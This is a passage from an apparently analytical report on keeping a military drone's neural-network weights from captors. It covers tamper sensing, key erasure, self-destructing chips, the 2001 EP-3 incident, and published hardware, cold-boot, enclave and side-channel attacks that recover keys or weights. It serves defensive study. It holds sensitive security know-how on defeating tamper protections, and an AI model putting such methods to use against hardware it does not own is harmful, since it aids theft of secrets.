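Many secure chips have sensors that erase their keys when something interferes with the clock or the power supply. Mitard and colleagues showed in 2025 that they could put AMD's Artix-7 and Kintex-7 chips into a kind of sleep before the sensors could respond. The chips kept their stored data while asleep, and the team recovered secret bits from them. Ruhr University Bochum's *Researchers Uncover New Security Vulnerability in FPGA Chips* (2025) reports that the attack also got past the alarm system of OpenTitan, an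 open-source root of trust, running on an FPGA.

The two manufacturers judged the risk differently. AMD accepted in *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* that both chip families were probably affected and said it was investigating 12 other product lines. Microchip's *PSIRT-118* (2025) listed one product, the PolarFire SoC, but considered it extremely unlikely that anyone would extract bitstream keys this way. The chip derives those keys in several steps from a PUF and uses them only during programming, which usually happens in a trusted place. This is a fair argument for Microchip's bitstreams, but it wouldn't hold for a drone that decrypts its model every time it starts, including in the enemy's laboratory.

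Both companies recommended adding a clock monitor with a fast reset that clears the key. A year later, Dana, Butler and colleagues defeated such a monitor on an AMD Spartan-7 chip in *Chypothermia* (2026). The monitor detected the attack and erased the key at room temperature, but it failed to detect the same attack in the cold, and the key was not erased. They also disabled clock sensors on a Microchip PolarFire chip and on AMD's Kria vision kit, a commercial board much like the one in the example drone. They describe a captured military drone as a realistic target. AMD and Microchip acknowledged the report in June 2026.

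The cold experiment did not demonstrate a complete theft. Dana and colleagues confirmed that the key had survived by waking the chip and reading the key in the ordinary way, whereas a thief would have to extract it with laser equipment or similar. They note, however, that such equipment can often be rented for a few hundred dollars an hour.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real weapons. Most of the successful recoveries were on the 7-Series, an older chip generation, though weapons often stay in service long after their chips are outdated. Military programs can also get protections that academics can't easily test, such as an AMD security monitor that Mitard and colleagues say is typically available only to defense and aerospace customers.

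### The National Security Agency's review

The Department of Defense's anti-tamper directive calls for a weapon's cryptography to be "commensurate" with its required level of anti-tamper. It defines the term only as "an equivalent protection or set of protections". The National Security Agency checks the match as part of its existing cryptography review and communications security review, and the Air Force, as Executive Agent, also has to confirm it.

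The drone's encryption algorithm is probably the easiest part to judge, because a cheap commercial board can run the same 256-bit algorithm as an expensive one. Designs differ in where the key is kept, how well the chip protects it from side-channel measurements, who loads it and how many drones share it. This is presumably why the AT plan must include a key management plan.

If the program requires protection that holds for two years against a foreign laboratory, the published attacks would make a 7-Series chip's built-in encryption hard to accept as the only barrier. The program office could choose a newer chip, put the old one in an enclosure that detects tampering, or load the key before each mission so that a crash erases it. Conversely, an elaborate key store is wasted if the decrypted weights then travel over exposed wires to a separate memory chip.

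### Once the weights are loaded

Encryption at rest works best when the encrypted file and the key are in different places. It protects the weights on a lost memory card, in an update on its way to the front, on a storage chip that broke off in a crash, and in a drone that lost its mission key when it lost power. If the drone still has its key and can start, the captor has to attack a chip or a running computer, which takes more skill and better equipment than copying a file.

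After startup, however, the weights are normally unencrypted in working memory. Isakov and colleagues describe an attacker who connects to the memory bus, the wires between the memory and the processor, and records the model as it loads. Encrypting working memory too can prevent this if the drone has enough power to decrypt the weights continuously. Without such protection, a captor who gets the drone running can read the weights without learning the key.

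## Detecting tampering, erasing secrets and destroying hardware

To stop a captor who attacks the running computer or its main chip, the drone must detect the attempt and destroy the secret before he reaches it. This requires a sensor that registers the intrusion, logic that distinguishes a real attack from a false alarm, and a response that finishes in time. If any of these fails, the weights remain on the drone.

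### Sensing an intrusion

A switch under the lid won't detect someone cutting through the side of the box. Designers can cover every side with a conductive mesh, a film printed with long, thin wires that fold back and forth across the surface. They wrap the film around the circuit board and set it in hard resin. A monitoring circuit runs a small current through the wires, and a hole that cuts a wire interrupts the current.

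The spacing determines how small a hole the mesh can catch. If the wires are w wide with gaps of g between them, a drill of diameter d is certain to cut right through at least one wire when

d ≥ 2w + g

If a mesh has wires and gaps 0.1 millimeters wide, any drill of 0.3 millimeters or more will cut completely through at least one wire. A finer drill may pass through a gap or only nick a wire, so some designs add a second layer of mesh that covers the gaps in the first.

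An attacker might also solder a bypass around the spot he wants to drill, so that current keeps flowing. Better monitors therefore measure resistance too. If someone bypasses half of a 1,000-ohm wire, the reading drops to about 500 ohms.

Volume sensing monitors the space inside the enclosure instead of its surface. In one kind, an antenna inside a metal box sends a weak radio signal, and a receiver records how the signal bounces off the walls and circuit boards. A metal needle pushed through a ventilation slot changes the pattern. This method suits computers that can't be completely sealed because they need airflow. But fans, loose cables and a case expanding in the sun also change the pattern, so the monitor has to tolerate some variation, and a patient attacker can try to stay within that tolerance.

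In 2022 the Pentagon's anti-tamper office requested proposals for a contract worth up to $499 million over ten years. The three areas of work were secure processing, cryptographic protection, and "volume protection and sensors" (Edwards, 2022).

Other sensors detect attacks that don't require opening anything. A very short dip in the supply voltage can make a processor skip an instruction, possibly the one that rejects a forged signature, so a voltage monitor resets the chip or erases its keys when the supply leaves its normal range. Temperature sensors detect chilling, which makes memory hold its contents longer and which Dana and colleagues used to extract a key despite a clock monitor. A light sensor can detect that a sealed case has been opened, because the inside is normally dark.

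The limits for these sensors are harder to set on a weapon than in a server room. A computer there that suddenly reads −20°C is probably under attack, but a drone may reach that temperature on an ordinary winter flight and later get very hot on a runway.

### FIPS 140-3 as a public yardstick

The Pentagon's anti-tamper levels are restricted, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a comparable scale in FIPS 140-3, its standard for cryptographic modules, the chips and boxes that hold keys and perform encryption. Utimaco (2021), a maker of such modules, tabulated the four physical security levels of the previous edition, and AMD's *Physical Security* describes what changed in the current one.

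| Level | Physical protection | What a captor would face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | An ordinary circuit board |
| 2 | Locks, or seals that show tampering | A seal he can simply break |
| 3 | Detection and response on covers and doors; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or testing under those conditions | Keys that vanish when he opens the lid, though perhaps not when he cuts through the side |
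| 4 | Detection and response over the whole enclosure; built-in protection against abnormal conditions and deliberately induced faults | An enclosure he has to enter without disturbing it |

Level 2 seals help when the owner can inspect the device later, as American inspectors do with exported weapons, but they don't help with a drone that won't be recovered. At Level 3, a module that detects tampering must immediately erase its unprotected secrets. The manufacturer can either build in protection that senses abnormal conditions or show through testing that the module stays secure under them. Level 4 requires the built-in protection.

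According to DataLocker, the previous edition described Level 4 modules as useful in "physically unprotected environments", which would include a field in enemy territory. However, most Level 4 products sit in server rooms, where they have mains power and no weight limit. Wrapping the drone's whole computer in mesh and resin would also trap the heat from its accelerator.

FIPS 140-3 also falls short of what the drone needs because it covers the module's own secrets, such as keys and passwords, but not a neural network. A Level 4 module could erase every key on time and still leave 50 megabytes of decrypted weights in the memory chips beside it.

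### The cost of false alarms

Sensors sometimes trip for no reason. Suppose the army has 1,000 drones, monitors all of them all year, and gets one false trigger per million hours of monitoring:

1,000 × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,000,000 hours = 8.76

About nine drones a year therefore erase themselves without anyone having touched them. Each drone averages one false alarm every 114 years, which gives it about a 16 percent chance of at least one over 20 years of service.

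Nine erased drones are a nuisance if a technician can reload the keys in ten minutes, but an expensive problem if the tamper response burned out the main chip. False alarms also may not be independent, so the average doesn't show the worst case. One bad batch of sensors or one unusually cold night could erase all of a unit's drones when it needs them.

The designers could add a second sensor. Suppose each sensor independently catches 95 percent of real attacks. If either can trigger erasure, the drone catches 99.75 percent of attacks, but false alarms double to about 18 a year. If both must trigger, accidental erasures nearly disappear, but the drone catches only about 90 percent of attacks, and an attacker can prevent erasure by disabling one sensor. It is also doubtful that the sensors would be independent, since dropping a crate could crack a case and trip both.

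The army could also switch off the monitoring while the drones are in a guarded warehouse. With 500 monitored hours a year instead of 8,760, the fleet would have one false alarm every two years. But the monitoring would then miss any tampering by a dishonest technician in the warehouse.

### Who or what may trigger erasure

A tamper sensor reacts only after someone has begun tampering with the computer. Erasing the model when the drone comes down would be safer, but the drone would then have to detect that it is lost, or someone would have to send it a signal.

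| Trigger | When it fails to erase | When it erases by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper sensor | The captor gets around it, or it has no power | Vibration, damp, repairs |
| Impact sensor | The drone comes down gently | A hard landing at its own base |
| Operator's radio command | The enemy jams the link, or the operator doesn't know the drone is lost | The operator gives up on it too early, or an enemy forges the command |
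| Timer | The captor gets in before the time runs out | A mission runs late |
| Leaving a permitted area | Jamming hides the drone's position | False navigation signals place it somewhere else |

An enemy can deliberately cause the mistakes in the last column. One who can't read the drone's weights may settle for making the drone erase them in flight, and false satellite navigation signals would do this to every drone in the area. Radio commands therefore need a digital signature and a serial number, so that nobody can forge a command or replay an old one. The signing key must be carefully guarded, because whoever steals it could order the whole fleet to erase its weights.

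An operator can consider things the drone can't sense, such as whether friendly troops are already heading to the crash site. He may also hesitate to give up an expensive machine while there is hope of recovering it. If the decision is his, he needs a rule, set before takeoff, for when to make it.

The drone's response can depend on how strong the evidence of tampering is. Any single warning could make the drone delete its key from working memory and wait for the operator to resend it. Permanent erasure could require either a signed command or two different warnings, such as an impact followed by light inside the case. US Air Force crews on RC-135 signals intelligence aircraft have used a similar progression, first destroying material they no longer needed, then overwriting the disks and clearing the encryption devices.

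Whatever the rule, erasing the recognition model shouldn't erase the flight software. A drone that can no longer recognize trucks can still fly home.

### Zeroization

Zeroization means erasing keys or other secrets so that nobody can recover them. Typically a circuit writes zeros, or patterns of ones and zeros, over every place that holds the key.

Larger secrets take longer to erase. If the drone can write to its storage at 500 megabytes per second, overwriting the 50-megabyte network takes 0.1 second. A 4-gigabyte language model, which a larger drone might carry to write reports in plain English, takes 8 seconds, which might be too long for a drone that has just hit the ground. At the same speed, a 256-bit key would take 64 billionths of a second. In practice the circuit needs longer than that to react, but it still finishes long before anyone can pull out a battery.

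However, the drone has to erase everything it could use to rebuild the key. If it stores the model key M encrypted under its own key Dᵢ, erasing M from working memory achieves little, because the drone will decrypt M again the next time it starts. Erasing Dᵢ as well prevents this.

Erasing a secret is easy when it is held in battery-backed memory. If it is stored in fuses, the chip can't restore the blown ones, so at best it can blow the rest to make the pattern meaningless. A physically unclonable function can't be erased because it consists of the chip's own irregularities. The drone could delete the helper data instead, but a captor who had already copied the storage chip could put the data back.

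### When the drone has no power

Sensors and erasing circuits need electricity, and a crash may disconnect the main battery. If a mesh monitor draws 20 millionths of an amp, a small one-amp-hour backup battery can run it for nearly six years. A captor can wait for the battery to run down, or chill it until it stops delivering enough current.

When the battery that powers the tamper detection dies, a key in memory that runs off the same battery disappears too, but a key stored in fuses stays in the chip unguarded. Designers who expect a weapon to be captured would therefore prefer a key that is lost without power to one that takes power to erase.

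The response also needs energy of its own. If the computer draws 10 watts while it overwrites its storage, the small network takes 1 joule and the language model 80. A capacitor of C farads that discharges from 12 volts to 6 supplies

½ × C × (12² − 6²) = 54 × C joules

The network therefore needs about 0.02 farad, which a few ordinary capacitors can provide. The language model needs about 1.5 farads, which would take a bank of much larger capacitors or another battery. Erasing a key takes so little energy that it hardly affects the design.

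### Weights that are already in working memory

A tamper response that erases only the key leaves the whole network readable, because the decrypted weights that the accelerator is using remain intact.

The response therefore has to overwrite working memory as well. This is much faster than overwriting storage. At an assumed 20 gigabytes per second, overwriting the small network takes 2.5 milliseconds and overwriting the language model takes 0.2 seconds. But the computer has to be running and under the control of its own software. If it has crashed or lost power, the weights remain in memory until they fade.

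Data in a computer's ordinary working memory fades more slowly after the power is cut than most people would expect. The memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, which leaks away, so the computer renews it many times a second. Halderman, Schoen, Heninger and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, filled the memory of several computers with known patterns, cut the power for different lengths of time and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperature, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. When they cooled the chips to about −50°C by spraying them from an upside-down can of compressed air, fewer than 1 percent of the bits were wrong after ten minutes. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, 0.17 percent were wrong.

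The team used this to recover disk encryption keys, either by restarting a computer with their own software or by moving its chilled memory to another machine. They had to correct the wrong bits, because a key with one error is useless. Model weights are easier to steal this way. An error rate of 0.17 percent would damage about 1.4 percent of the drone's 8-bit weights, but Isakov and colleagues reported that networks tolerate random errors well. The stolen copy might therefore work without repair, and if it didn't, some retraining could probably fix it.

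Newer memory made the attack harder for a while. In *On the Practicability of Cold Boot Attacks*, Gruhn and Müller (2013) largely confirmed the 2008 results for the two older generations they tested, but could not reproduce the attack on any of five DDR3 setups. One obstacle is that newer processors scramble the data they write to memory, mainly to reduce electrical noise. In *Lest We Forget*, Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) undid the scrambling on DDR3 with at most 128 bytes of known content. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) then extracted encryption keys from scrambled DDR4 memory in *Cold Boot Attacks Are Still Hot*. An adversary who knows which public model the drone's network started from would have plenty of known content to use in undoing the scrambling.

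These experiments used PCs. The memory on a small embedded board is normally soldered down, so a captor can't just move it to another machine, and the heat needed to unsolder it makes the charges leak faster. Secure boot should prevent the captor from restarting the board with their own software. The attack is still plausible enough that the drone should overwrite its weights before it cuts the power, rather than rely on the power cut to erase them.

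### Flash storage and the sanitization rules

Overwriting the stored model does not reliably erase it. Flash memory cells wear out after a limited number of erasures, so the drive's controller spreads writes evenly across them. When software overwrites a file, the controller usually writes the new data to fresh cells and only marks the old ones for later erasure. Someone who removes the chips and reads them directly may therefore still find the file, even though software reading the drive gets only zeros.

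Drives also have spare cells that software can't address. A 64-gigabyte drive that keeps 7 percent in reserve has about 4.5 gigabytes of spare space, enough for some 90 copies of the drone's network. If a developer stored the weights unencrypted during testing, a copy could survive there for years. Encrypting the model before it is first written to the drive avoids this problem, because any leftover copies are then encrypted too.

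The government's public guidance on erasing data is NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Special Publication 800-88, second revision, September 2025). It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so a foreign intelligence service may still be able to recover data from a drive that was erased well enough to sell to an ordinary buyer.

The guidelines keep three long-standing methods. Clearing a drive overwrites it through its normal commands, which stops simple recovery. Purging makes recovery infeasible even for a good laboratory. Destroying does the same and also leaves the drive unusable. Cryptographic erase, which erases the key to encrypted data, is a form of purging.

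The new revision drops most of its own technical instructions and refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard their organization has approved. It keeps and expands its guidance on cryptographic erase, for example on which keys qualify and when it may be acceptable to manage them outside the drive. For erasing the keys, it refers to the zeroization rules in ISO/IEC 19790, the international standard on which FIPS 140-3 is based.

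The obvious weakness of cryptographic erase is any copy of the key kept outside the drone. The drone's program office will certainly keep one because it has to load the key onto new drones. Erasing the drone's copy protects the captured model only as long as the office's copy stays secret.

These rules apply to the drone only to a limited extent because they cover equipment that an organization is disposing of, reusing or sending away, when technicians have time to check the result. NIST's guidelines also don't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for them approve, as Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) note in their draft of the revision. For a weapon, the National Security Agency's specifications matter more.

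### Destroying the hardware

Physical destruction avoids several of these difficulties. It works on fuses and physically unclonable functions, doesn't depend on the drive's controller, and can remove circuitry that is itself secret. The traditional methods are a small pyrotechnic charge that burns or blasts the chip and a chemical that corrodes it.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, sought electronics for its Vanishing Programmable Resources program that could destroy themselves on a radio command, after a set time or when their surroundings changed, according to Defense One's *DARPA aims to turn computer chips into dust* (2014). Fortune (2015) put the program's budget at about $18 million.

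IBM received a $3,455,473 award in January 2014. The award notice, which SAM Daily (2014) reproduced, describes attaching ordinary chips to strained glass. A fuse or a layer of reactive metal would shatter the glass, and the shattering glass would reduce the chip to powder.

PARC, Xerox's research laboratory, demonstrated a working version in September 2015 at a DARPA event in St. Louis. Its engineers had built a circuit on Gorilla Glass, the toughened glass in phone screens. They stressed the glass by swapping some of its ions for others, as PARC's Gregory Whiting explained in The Register (2015). A light signal switched on a tiny heater, the heat started a crack, and the stress broke the glass and the circuit into thousands of pieces. Industry Analysts' *DARPA-Funded Vanishing Electronics Offers Commercial Promise in Personal Data Protection* says this took a couple of seconds, while International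 Business Times' *A computer chip that self-destructs in seconds* says ten.

PARC suggested using the technology for encryption keys, which is a better use than storing models. Modern flash chips hold roughly 10 gigabits or more per square millimeter, so 50 megabytes fits in a square 0.2 millimeters on a side, and one fragment of a shattered chip could in principle contain the drone's entire network. In practice, the controller scatters a file around the chip, and reading broken flash would be extremely difficult. But if the stored weights were encrypted, shattering the chip that holds the key protects them even if someone can read the flash.

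The demonstration showed that an ordinary-looking chip can destroy itself quickly without explosives, but not that stressed glass would survive ten years of vibration, heat and hard landings.

The main objection to explosive charges is safety. A charge could injure a technician who opens the case or start a fire aboard a ship. Engineers can make storage safer with a device that arms the charge only after launch, as a missile's fuze does for its warhead. But a drone that lands with a live charge endangers its ground crew, and a charge that disarms itself on landing won't protect a drone that lands in the wrong place.

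The other complaints about explosives concern storage and transport. Explosives need approved magazines, trained handlers, special paperwork for air freight, and replacement as they age. These requirements add little burden for a missile, which already contains a warhead and a rocket motor, but they could change how a whole unit operates with a reconnaissance drone that soldiers would otherwise carry in the back of a truck. Stressed glass and key erasure avoid most of these requirements.

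Charges that go off when somebody opens the case may also fall under the 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons, which restricts booby traps and defines them as devices designed to kill or injure. A charge just big enough to ruin a chip isn't designed to hurt anyone, but a larger one would be harder to defend legally, especially in a drone that a farmer or a child might find.

Destruction also hurts the owner, because friendly troops who recover the drone can't repair its computer or find out why the drone crashed. For most drones, erasing the keys and overwriting the weights seems to be enough, with destruction reserved for munitions and for chips whose circuits are themselves secret.

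### The EP-3 on Hainan

The best-documented case of emergency destruction relied on a crew rather than sensors. On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3E, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, over the South China Sea. The pilot regained control and landed at a Chinese air base on the island of Hainan 29 minutes after the collision. The 24 crew members left the aircraft about 26 minutes later.

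In a joint review completed that July, the US Navy and NSA described what the crew did with the secrets on board. Edward Snowden leaked the review, and The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017) made it public.

| Item | What the crew did | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 encryption devices | Zeroized them | The devices survived; the review judged their keys unrecoverable |
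| Paper keys and codebooks | Threw most of them out of a hatch and tore up the rest | About 95 percent was gone; US experts showed that they could reassemble such scraps |
| Three laptops for radar signals | Hit them with an axe and threw two out | The third stayed on board with its data intact |
| Computer for processing weapons-control signals | Threw it on the floor | All data compromised |
| Laptop with signals-analysis software | Stowed it in the galley | All data compromised |
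| Installed radar receivers | Cleared their memories and smashed displays and controls | The tuners and signal processors survived |

The axe was a dull hatchet, about 16 inches long, meant for cutting an escape route. Crew members also used a metal box full of cryptographic material as a hammer, until it burst open and they had to spend time picking up the contents. They attacked the screens and knobs in front of them because nobody had taught them which parts mattered. Some of the most sensitive equipment stayed on board because the officer in charge of it expected the plane to land in the sea and sink.

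Investigators later repeated the destruction at an Army test center, dropping and stomping on similar computers. None of the three types suffered enough damage to rule out recovering the data. When China returned the aircraft in pieces, the disks from two of the computers were shattered. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese had copied the disks before breaking them.

The Navy's investigation, released in censored form in 2003, found it "highly probable" that China had obtained classified material. It did not fault the crew, saying they had very little time and were probably still in shock, according to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*. The leaked review concluded that the crew had enough time to throw out everything sensitive and that poor training was the main cause of the loss. Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The two findings are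 compatible, since half an hour may be enough only for a crew that has practiced.

The reviewers rated the damage to American cryptography as low and gave most of the credit to its designers, who assume that an enemy will eventually get each device. The secret part is a key that normally changes every day. The Americans replaced nearly all the exposed keys within 15 hours, but took until April 12 to replace a worldwide GPS key with 250,000 users. The signals intelligence equipment was not designed to withstand capture, so its protection depended on someone destroying it in time. The reviewers rated the damage to tactical signals intelligence as medium.

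The reviewers recommended encrypting the computers, carrying less unnecessary material on board, and marking each hard drive to show where to hit it. They also wanted source code removed from fielded software, because it would help an adversary extend what they had captured.

A neural network is more like the lost signals software than a cryptographic key. If the model were encrypted and its key erased, a captor could take the drone apart without recovering the model, just as China could take apart the 16 zeroized devices without learning the keys. But if the weights get out, the Americans can't issue replacements in 15 hours, because they have to train a different network first.

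## Protecting the model while it runs

A drone can erase its weights only if it detects tampering, and a patient captor will try not to trigger the erasure. He may connect a power supply, let the drone start and unlock its own model, and take measurements while it runs the model to identify vehicles. The weights therefore need protection while the drone is using them.

### From storage to the arithmetic units

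On an ordinary commercial board, the weights are encrypted in only one of the five places they pass through.

| Where the weights are | Form | When |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Always |
| Main memory | Readable | From startup until the power fails |
| Memory bus | Readable | During every camera frame |
| The accelerator's own memory | Readable | For a few thousandths of a second at a time |
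| Arithmetic units | Readable | During each multiplication |

Main memory and the bus are outside the main chip, so a captor can reach them by attaching probes to the circuit board. The accelerator's memory and arithmetic units are usually inside the chip, so he needs laboratory equipment to observe them.

Neural networks are harder to protect in use than keys, mainly because they are so much larger. The drone's storage key is 32 bytes long, fits inside the chip and has done its job once the model is loaded. The weights take up 50 megabytes, and Isakov and colleagues note that networks are typically larger than a modern processor's largest cache, the fast memory on the chip itself. If the accelerator can hold 4 megabytes, it has to work through the network a piece at a time, discarding each piece to make room for the next. By the end of the frame, it has discarded nearly everything it needs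 for the next one. At 30 frames a second, the traffic is

50 MB × 30 = 1.5 GB per second

and the whole network crosses the bus 108,000 times in an hour's flight. A data center can reduce this traffic by fetching a layer once and applying it to hundreds of customers' pictures. The drone can't wait for hundreds of frames to accumulate.

The results that one layer passes to the next may not fit on the chip either. Isakov and colleagues warn that an attacker can infer the weights from these intermediate results, so designers need to encrypt the results too. A network small enough to stay on the chip would avoid the problem, but it would probably recognize fewer vehicles.

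### Encrypting working memory

Some processors have an encryption circuit where the memory wires leave the chip. It encrypts everything the processor writes to memory and decrypts everything that comes back, so a probe on those wires picks up only encrypted data. Decrypting every read uses power and adds a slight delay.

Encryption doesn't hide when the processor reads memory or how much it reads. Each layer produces its own pattern of traffic, and Isakov and colleagues explain that this pattern reveals the network's structure even if the contents stay secret. Disguising the addresses doesn't help much, because the timing still reveals the layers. The accelerator can fetch weights ahead of time at a constant rate, or fill quiet moments with fake reads. For most networks, engineers can schedule the fake reads in advance, since the calculations are the same for every picture.

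The example drone uses a published architecture, so its structure isn't much of a secret. But the traffic might help a captor work out which public model the program started from. That would give him a head start on finding camouflage that fools the drone.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor isolated from the device's other software, including the operating system. A captor who exploits a flaw to take control of a drone's operating system still can't read a model inside the protected area. The area can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that particular software is running on genuine protected hardware. A model's owner can require an attestation before sending the weights.

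Many embedded boards have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal and a secure side. *GUARANTEE* (Siby, Abdollahi et al., 2024) puts the secure side's memory in current implementations at roughly 16 to 64 mebibytes. The drone's 50-megabyte network might just fit in the largest of these, but the secure side must also hold the runtime software and intermediate results. TrustZone's designers meant it for small services such as key management, and a small secure side has fewer flaws to exploit.

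Arm's newer Confidential Computing Architecture can give a protected area as much memory as the device has to spare. Siby and colleagues put an entire image-recognition model inside one and found that running it there took 1.7 times as many instructions as running it in an ordinary virtual machine. They used a simulator because no chips with the new architecture were available, so the figure is only a rough guide to running time. Their threat model excludes side-channel attacks.

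The drone also needs its accelerator, so protecting the main processor achieves little if the weights then go to an unprotected graphics processor. Siby and colleagues mention a research system called Acai that gives protected areas secure access to accelerators, and say their framework could use it for larger models.

### Three attacks on server memory

In the autumn of 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on the protected environments in server processors, all of which involved placing a small device between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven in Belgium announced Battering RAM, on which its researchers worked with the University of Birmingham. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the third attack, in which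 the same two universities extended that work to newer memory.

| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Under 50 euros | Sensitive data from protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key; signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

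Chuang and colleagues built such equipment from secondhand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They report that earlier work had put its cost at around $170,000. A program office that dismissed these attacks as too expensive for most adversaries would have to reconsider.

Someone with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected computer pass for a protected one. Chuang and colleagues also did this with graphics processors, running AI software without protection while presenting a valid NVIDIA attestation from another machine. If a ground station sends new weights to any drone that produces a valid attestation, an adversary with a key from one captured drone might be able to request the next version of the model without capturing another drone.

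The three attacks in the table recovered keys and other data, and none targeted a neural network. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that recovered model weights by studying encrypted data, which suggests that neural networks are vulnerable too.

The same equipment may not work on a drone, because servers hold their memory in slots, whereas a small embedded board usually has it soldered down. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, or core (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). A server's operator already has that control, but someone who captured a drone with secure boot would have to break in first. However, the server environments that were attacked were some of the best protected on the market, and a cheap embedded board may not encrypt its memory at all.

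### Why makers exclude physical attack

Intel said that attacks such as Battering RAM and WireTap are outside the scope of its memory encryption, which gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access and no protection against altered or outdated data. The company therefore didn't plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its announcement about the later attack. AMD also considers these attacks out of scope, according to Chuang and colleagues.

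The exclusion comes partly from a decision about speed and memory size. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Server customers needed far more, and the newer design covers up to a terabyte. *SecScale* (2024) describes the newer encryption as much faster and more scalable, but says it lacks the earlier design's protection against replay, in which an attacker puts an old copy of the data back into memory. The newer encryption also always produces the same result for the same data at the same address, so an observer can tell when a value repeats and, if only a few values are possible, may be able to work out which one it is.

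A drone's weights are probably less exposed to this than a key is, because a block of 16 weights has far too many possible values to list and stays the same for the whole flight. But software that shares the memory with the weights may handle keys, and those could help an attacker recover the model.

Intel also had a reasonable argument for the design. *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025) explains that SGX uses encryption only to protect data outside the processor package. Separate access controls inside the processor keep one program from reading another's data, so changing the encryption doesn't weaken them. This suits a company that rents a server, worries about malicious software on it, and relies on the data center's guards to stop anyone from tampering with the hardware.

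Anti-tamper is meant for cases where an adversary has physical possession of the hardware, which these guarantees exclude. AMD likewise told customers to treat physical possession as out of scope for its programmable chips. A weapons program can still use such products, but it has to supply the physical protection itself, for example by putting the processor and memory together inside a tamper-detecting enclosure.

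Software updates won't remove the need for one. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it can't change the memory encryption in current processors through an update. Newer Intel server chips do have an optional mode that checks memory integrity, which Intel says gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM.

### Protecting only some layers

Because the protected area on most embedded boards is small, several research teams have put only part of a network inside it and left the rest to the ordinary accelerator. They have tried protecting the first, middle, or last layers, or the nonlinear steps between layers. Siby and colleagues cite two studies showing that these arrangements are vulnerable to privacy attacks. A thief who can read most of a network can also rebuild the rest more easily, because he only needs to train replacements for the missing layers.

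In a newer approach, developers decide what to hide before training. TEESlice, for example, runs a public model outside the protected area and a small private part inside it. This would suit a drone program that fine-tuned a public model and stored the changes in a separate file. The adversary can download the public part anyway, and a private part of 2 megabytes would fit even in the smallest TrustZone memory.

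The two parts must still exchange intermediate results every frame. If the accelerator's memory is readable, a captor can record the private part's inputs and outputs and train an imitation of it. The protected area also runs on the main processor, which is slower than the accelerator. Both are reasons to keep the private part small, but if it is too small, it may not hold the whole advantage the program wants to protect.

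### Scrambled weights and encrypted arithmetic

Obfuscation means storing weights in a disguised form that takes fewer resources to undo than proper encryption. Isakov and colleagues describe an accelerator design that keeps the weights scrambled in main memory and unscrambles them on the chip. It gets its random numbers from a physically unclonable function, so there is no stored key to steal. They present it as a lower-power but less secure substitute for encryption. It might be good enough for a cheap drone whose model the program replaces every few months.

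Rearranging the network would not be enough to protect it. If engineers shuffle the neurons in a layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, the network still gives exactly the same answers, so a thief can run the shuffled file without unshuffling it.

Homomorphic encryption does arithmetic directly on encrypted numbers, so the weights would never have to appear in readable form. Isakov and colleagues say it takes 100 to 1,000 times the normal running time. At that speed, a drone that should handle 30 frames a second would finish one every 3 to 33 seconds. Later work has made private computation considerably faster, and Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, cite one method that takes only 13 times the normal running time.

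Besides being slow, homomorphic encryption leaves the output encrypted under the same key as the weights, so a drone that can decrypt its own output carries a key that also decrypts the model. The drone could send the output home for decryption, but then it would depend on its radio link. Homomorphic encryption works better for a hospital that sends encrypted scans to someone else's server and decrypts the results itself.

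### What a running accelerator gives off

Even with memory encryption and protected areas, the arithmetic units work on unencrypted weights. The chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with those weights, and researchers have used these variations to learn about neural networks without accessing the memory.

*TPUXtract* (2024) describes an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a small commercial accelerator, that recovered the settings of each layer from the chip's emissions. The paper gives the attack's accuracy as 99.91 percent. The settings include layer types, numbers of nodes, filter sizes and activation functions, according to NC State, the university behind the work. The test networks included MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, all published designs. Nate Nelson, who reported on the study for Dark Reading, wrote that the team used many thousands of dollars' worth of equipment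 and that the method essentially lets an attacker steal a model. The second claim goes too far for a network like the drone's, because the attack recovers the structure, which is already public in that case, and the attacker would still have to find the weights.

Other teams have recovered weights. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that graphics processors in edge devices leak them, and lists drones among the products that expose models to physical access. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) cite successful attacks on simple processors, programmable chips and NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are commonly used in robots. On the Jetson, attackers extracted weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network of practical size. This is still far short of copying 50 million weights.

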